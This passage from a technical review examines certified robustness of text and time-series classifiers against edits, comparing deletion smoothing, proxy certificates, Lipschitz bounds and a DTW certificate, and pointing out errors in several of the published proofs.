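
The vote can also favour one label. Attackers want malware to look benign but rarely want the reverse, so a detector might call a file malicious even if only a small share of its copies look malicious. By adjusting the threshold for this share, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. According to the formula, a threshold of 5.4% allows such a radius, but it limits the radius for benign files to 11 bytes.

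### Deletion rates that depend on length

A rate of 99.5% suits a program of 250,000 bytes but would leave a 100-word review almost empty. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues therefore set the rate according to the length n of the input:

ψ(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n).

p₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the average number of tokens that remain in a long input. They choose k so that an input of average length gets the rate p₀. With p₀ = 0.9 and an average length of 200 tokens, k is 20. A text of 400 tokens gets a rate of 95%, and one of 2,000 tokens gets 99%. For substitutions, which leave the length and hence the rate unchanged, the maximum radius rises from 6 at 200 tokens to 13 at 400 and 68 at 2,000.

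Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the rate. If an attacker adds one token to the 400-token text, the rate rises from 0.95 to 0.950125. A shortened copy of the common subsequence then has different probabilities under v and w. The ratio of these probabilities depends on how many tokens remain, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which the base classifier is right mainly on the copy lengths that become rarer.

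The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of v, w and their longest common subsequence. The algorithm can therefore check each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts instead of each sequence. For example, ten edits allow 66 combinations. The algorithm increases the number of edits until some combination fails.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with the language model RoBERTa on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, film reviews from IMDB, spam emails and unreliable news articles. They compared it with deletion at a fixed rate and with a method that masks tokens and certifies robustness only to substitutions. They also tested AdaptDel+, which groups inputs by length and tunes k for each group. The adaptive methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered accuracy by zero to two percentage points. The gains were largest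 on long texts, while results on the shorter half of the Yelp reviews were mixed.

The paper also reports that the median number of sequences covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to only about five more edits, since going from 10 substitutions to 11 already multiplies the number of sequences by about two million.

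### Proxy certificates

AdaptDel runs the network 5,000 times for each input, 1,000 times to find the label and 4,000 to certify it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of these runs with the *proxy*, a test that takes little compute. The proxy draws one noisy copy of the input and approves the label if the network's score for that label on the copy exceeds a threshold λ.

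To choose λ, they compute the full certificate for a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the reference distribution. The proxy's approval can be false only if the full certificate rejects the input, so they pick the lowest λ at which the proxy approves such inputs rarely enough, with a safety margin for later perturbations.

The full certificate applies to each input individually, but the proxy's guarantee holds only on average. If an attacker perturbs each future input within the permitted distance, the proxy accepts a flipped label for at most a share α of them on average, and α was 5% in the experiments. The average is also taken over the choice of calibration inputs. Unlike the statistical guarantees for surrogates, this guarantee covers unusual neighbours of typical inputs.

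On ImageNet photographs, the number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, with 50 used to determine the label and one to decide whether to approve it. The share of certified images fell from 70% to 56%. Computing the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects raises the share to 72%, but also raises the average number of runs to 829.

The text experiment used RoBERTa with random deletion on AG-News, a collection of short news articles that the model sorts into four topics.

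| Edits | Full certificate accepts | Proxy approves | Proxy approves but full certificate rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

The last column stays below 5% of all inputs, as promised, but at five edits it makes up almost three quarters of the proxy's approvals. An individual approval at this distance therefore gives the user little assurance.

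Zargarbashi and colleagues state the text guarantee for insertions, but they swap the formulas for insertions and deletions. Suppose the proxy approves a copy only if it contains a certain word, which the original text lacks. If an attacker inserts that word, it survives in a copy with probability 1 − p, so at p = 0.9 the approval rate rises from 0 to 10%, whereas the paper's formula gives 0. The calibration they describe does protect against deletions, because any copy of the shortened text could also have come from the original.

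### Bounding the effect of one edit

A Lipschitz bound can certify a label without random sampling. Let the *margin* be the difference between the score of the predicted label and the next highest score, which the verifier gets by running the network once. If one edit changes the difference between any two scores by at most G, then k edits change it by at most kG, so the label cannot change as long as kG is less than the margin. For example, with a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, no two edits can change the label.

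In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) compute such a G for convolutional text classifiers. The network turns each character into a vector and slides filters over windows of q characters. It applies ReLU to the results, sums them over all positions and computes a score for each class from the sums.

Their method, LipsLev, bounds each layer separately and multiplies the bounds. After the first layer, the sequence consists of vectors of real numbers, where counting edits would treat a tiny change as a full substitution. They therefore use *ERP distance*, which aligns two sequences as edit distance does but charges for the size of each change. Replacing a vector costs the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting one costs its length. The layers contribute these factors:

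- For the embedding, the factor M(E) is the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two such vectors, whichever is larger.
- For a convolution, the factor M(K) is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices, because each character appears once at every position of the sliding window.
- ReLU contributes a factor of 1, and the last layer contributes the norm of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

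The resulting G is correct for substitutions but can be too small for insertions and deletions. An insertion also separates characters that shared a window, which the factor M(K) does not account for. Suppose a has the value ½, b has the value −½, and a filter of width 10 subtracts the first value in its window from the last. Then M(E) = 1 and M(K) = 2, so one edit should change the sum by at most 2. On the text "ab" repeated ten times, five complete windows have the value 1 and the others contribute nothing after ReLU. Inserting an a in the middle leaves only one such window. The windows that extend past the ends of the text contribute as much as before, so the sum falls by 4.

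For a single convolutional layer, multiplying G by q corrects the bound. An insertion affects at most q windows, and each changes by at most M(K) · M(E) before the last layer. The experiments used one layer, with q = 5 for SST-2 and q = 10 for the other data sets, so the corrected radii would be a fifth or a tenth as large before rounding down.

The bound is useless without special training, even at its published value. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, ordinary networks reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but their values of G ranged from 129 to 2,850, and LipsLev certified none of their predictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This reduced accuracy on SST-2 to between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always guessing the more common class.

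For each data set, the table shows the published results for the norm that certified the most at one edit. "Exact" means the researchers tested every neighbour. "After attack" is the accuracy that remained when an attack program searched for label changes.

| Data set | Accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | After attack, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
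| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

The LipsLev figures never exceed the exact result or the accuracy after the attack, so the totals show no sign of false certificates. But because of the error in the proof, the two LipsLev columns are not guaranteed to be lower bounds. The method's advantage is speed. On AG-News, LipsLev took a hundredth of a second per text, while testing all neighbours at distance 1 (up to 85,686 of them) took 29 seconds.

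With a repaired constant, a LipsLev certificate would hold with certainty and apply to the deployed network itself. The network must be convolutional and trained for this purpose. Deletion smoothing works with any base classifier, including transformers, and Huang and colleagues note in *AdaptDel* that it achieves much higher accuracy and stronger guarantees. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers: standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, a tokenizer (which groups characters into tokens before the network reads them) would need its own bound, and transformers without a tokenizer do poorly at classifying text character by character.

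### Dynamic time warping and other alignment costs

Neither method extends directly to DTW. A DTW neighbourhood contains arbitrarily long sequences, and the lower bound pʳ · μ(v) for deletion smoothing approaches 0 as the number r of insertions grows. A Lipschitz bound requires sequences at distance 0 to have the same score, so the network would have to score 1, 4, 6 and 1, 1, 4, 6 identically, since their DTW distance is 0. ERP, another alignment distance for time series, has a similar problem because inserting a 0 doesn't change the distance but can change the output of a convolution.

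Liu and colleagues describe their 2026 method for anomaly detectors as the first certificate under DTW. The method adds Gaussian noise to every reading in a fixed-length window and uses the median anomaly score over many noisy copies. A standard result about Gaussian noise then gives a Euclidean radius r within which the detector's decision cannot change.

To convert the Euclidean radius r into a DTW radius, they allow the alignment to match only readings at most four time steps apart. Each reading of the perturbed series must therefore match some reading of v within four steps. Let Δᵢ be the largest difference between vᵢ and any reading of v within four steps, and let R = √(Σ Δᵢ²). Their DTW distance uses squared differences, so if a series is at DTW distance e from v, its Euclidean distance from v is at most R + e by the triangle inequality. If r > R, every series within DTW distance r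 − R of v lies inside the Euclidean ball.

Liu and colleagues give a different formula,

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ. The two formulas agree if only one Δᵢ differs from 0. Otherwise, theirs gives a larger radius, which can be wrong. Take the series 0, 1, …, 9, let the alignment shift readings by at most one step, and let r = 6.3. Then M = 1, R = √10, and the formula gives e = 4.54. Adding 2 to every reading produces a series at DTW distance √17 ≈ 4.12, which should be covered. But its Euclidean distance from the original is √40 ≈ 6.32, just outside the ball in which the decision is certain. The corrected radius is 6.3 − √10 ≈ 3.14.

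In the experiments, three detectors read windows of 50 time steps from data such as spacecraft telemetry, server logs and water-quality measurements. With the default noise level, between 11% and almost 100% of the windows had a non-zero radius, depending on the data set and detector. The correction does not affect these shares, since both formulas require r > R. The mean radii, between 0.01 and 0.35, may be too large by a factor of up to √50, or about seven.

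The condition r > R also limits the method to series that change slowly. With 1,000 noisy copies and the default noise level, r is at most about 1.23. If all 50 values of Δᵢ are equal, each must be below 0.17, so no reading can differ by more than 0.17 from any other reading within four steps of it.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the detectors with perturbations up to a DTW distance of 1. On one data set, their method had an *F1 score* of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a smoothed detector with an ordinary Euclidean certificate. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. The attacks went well beyond the average certified radius, so these scores measure resistance only to the attack tested. Liu and colleagues leave time-series classifiers to future work, and there appears to be no DTW certificate yet for neural networks that read series of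 varying length.
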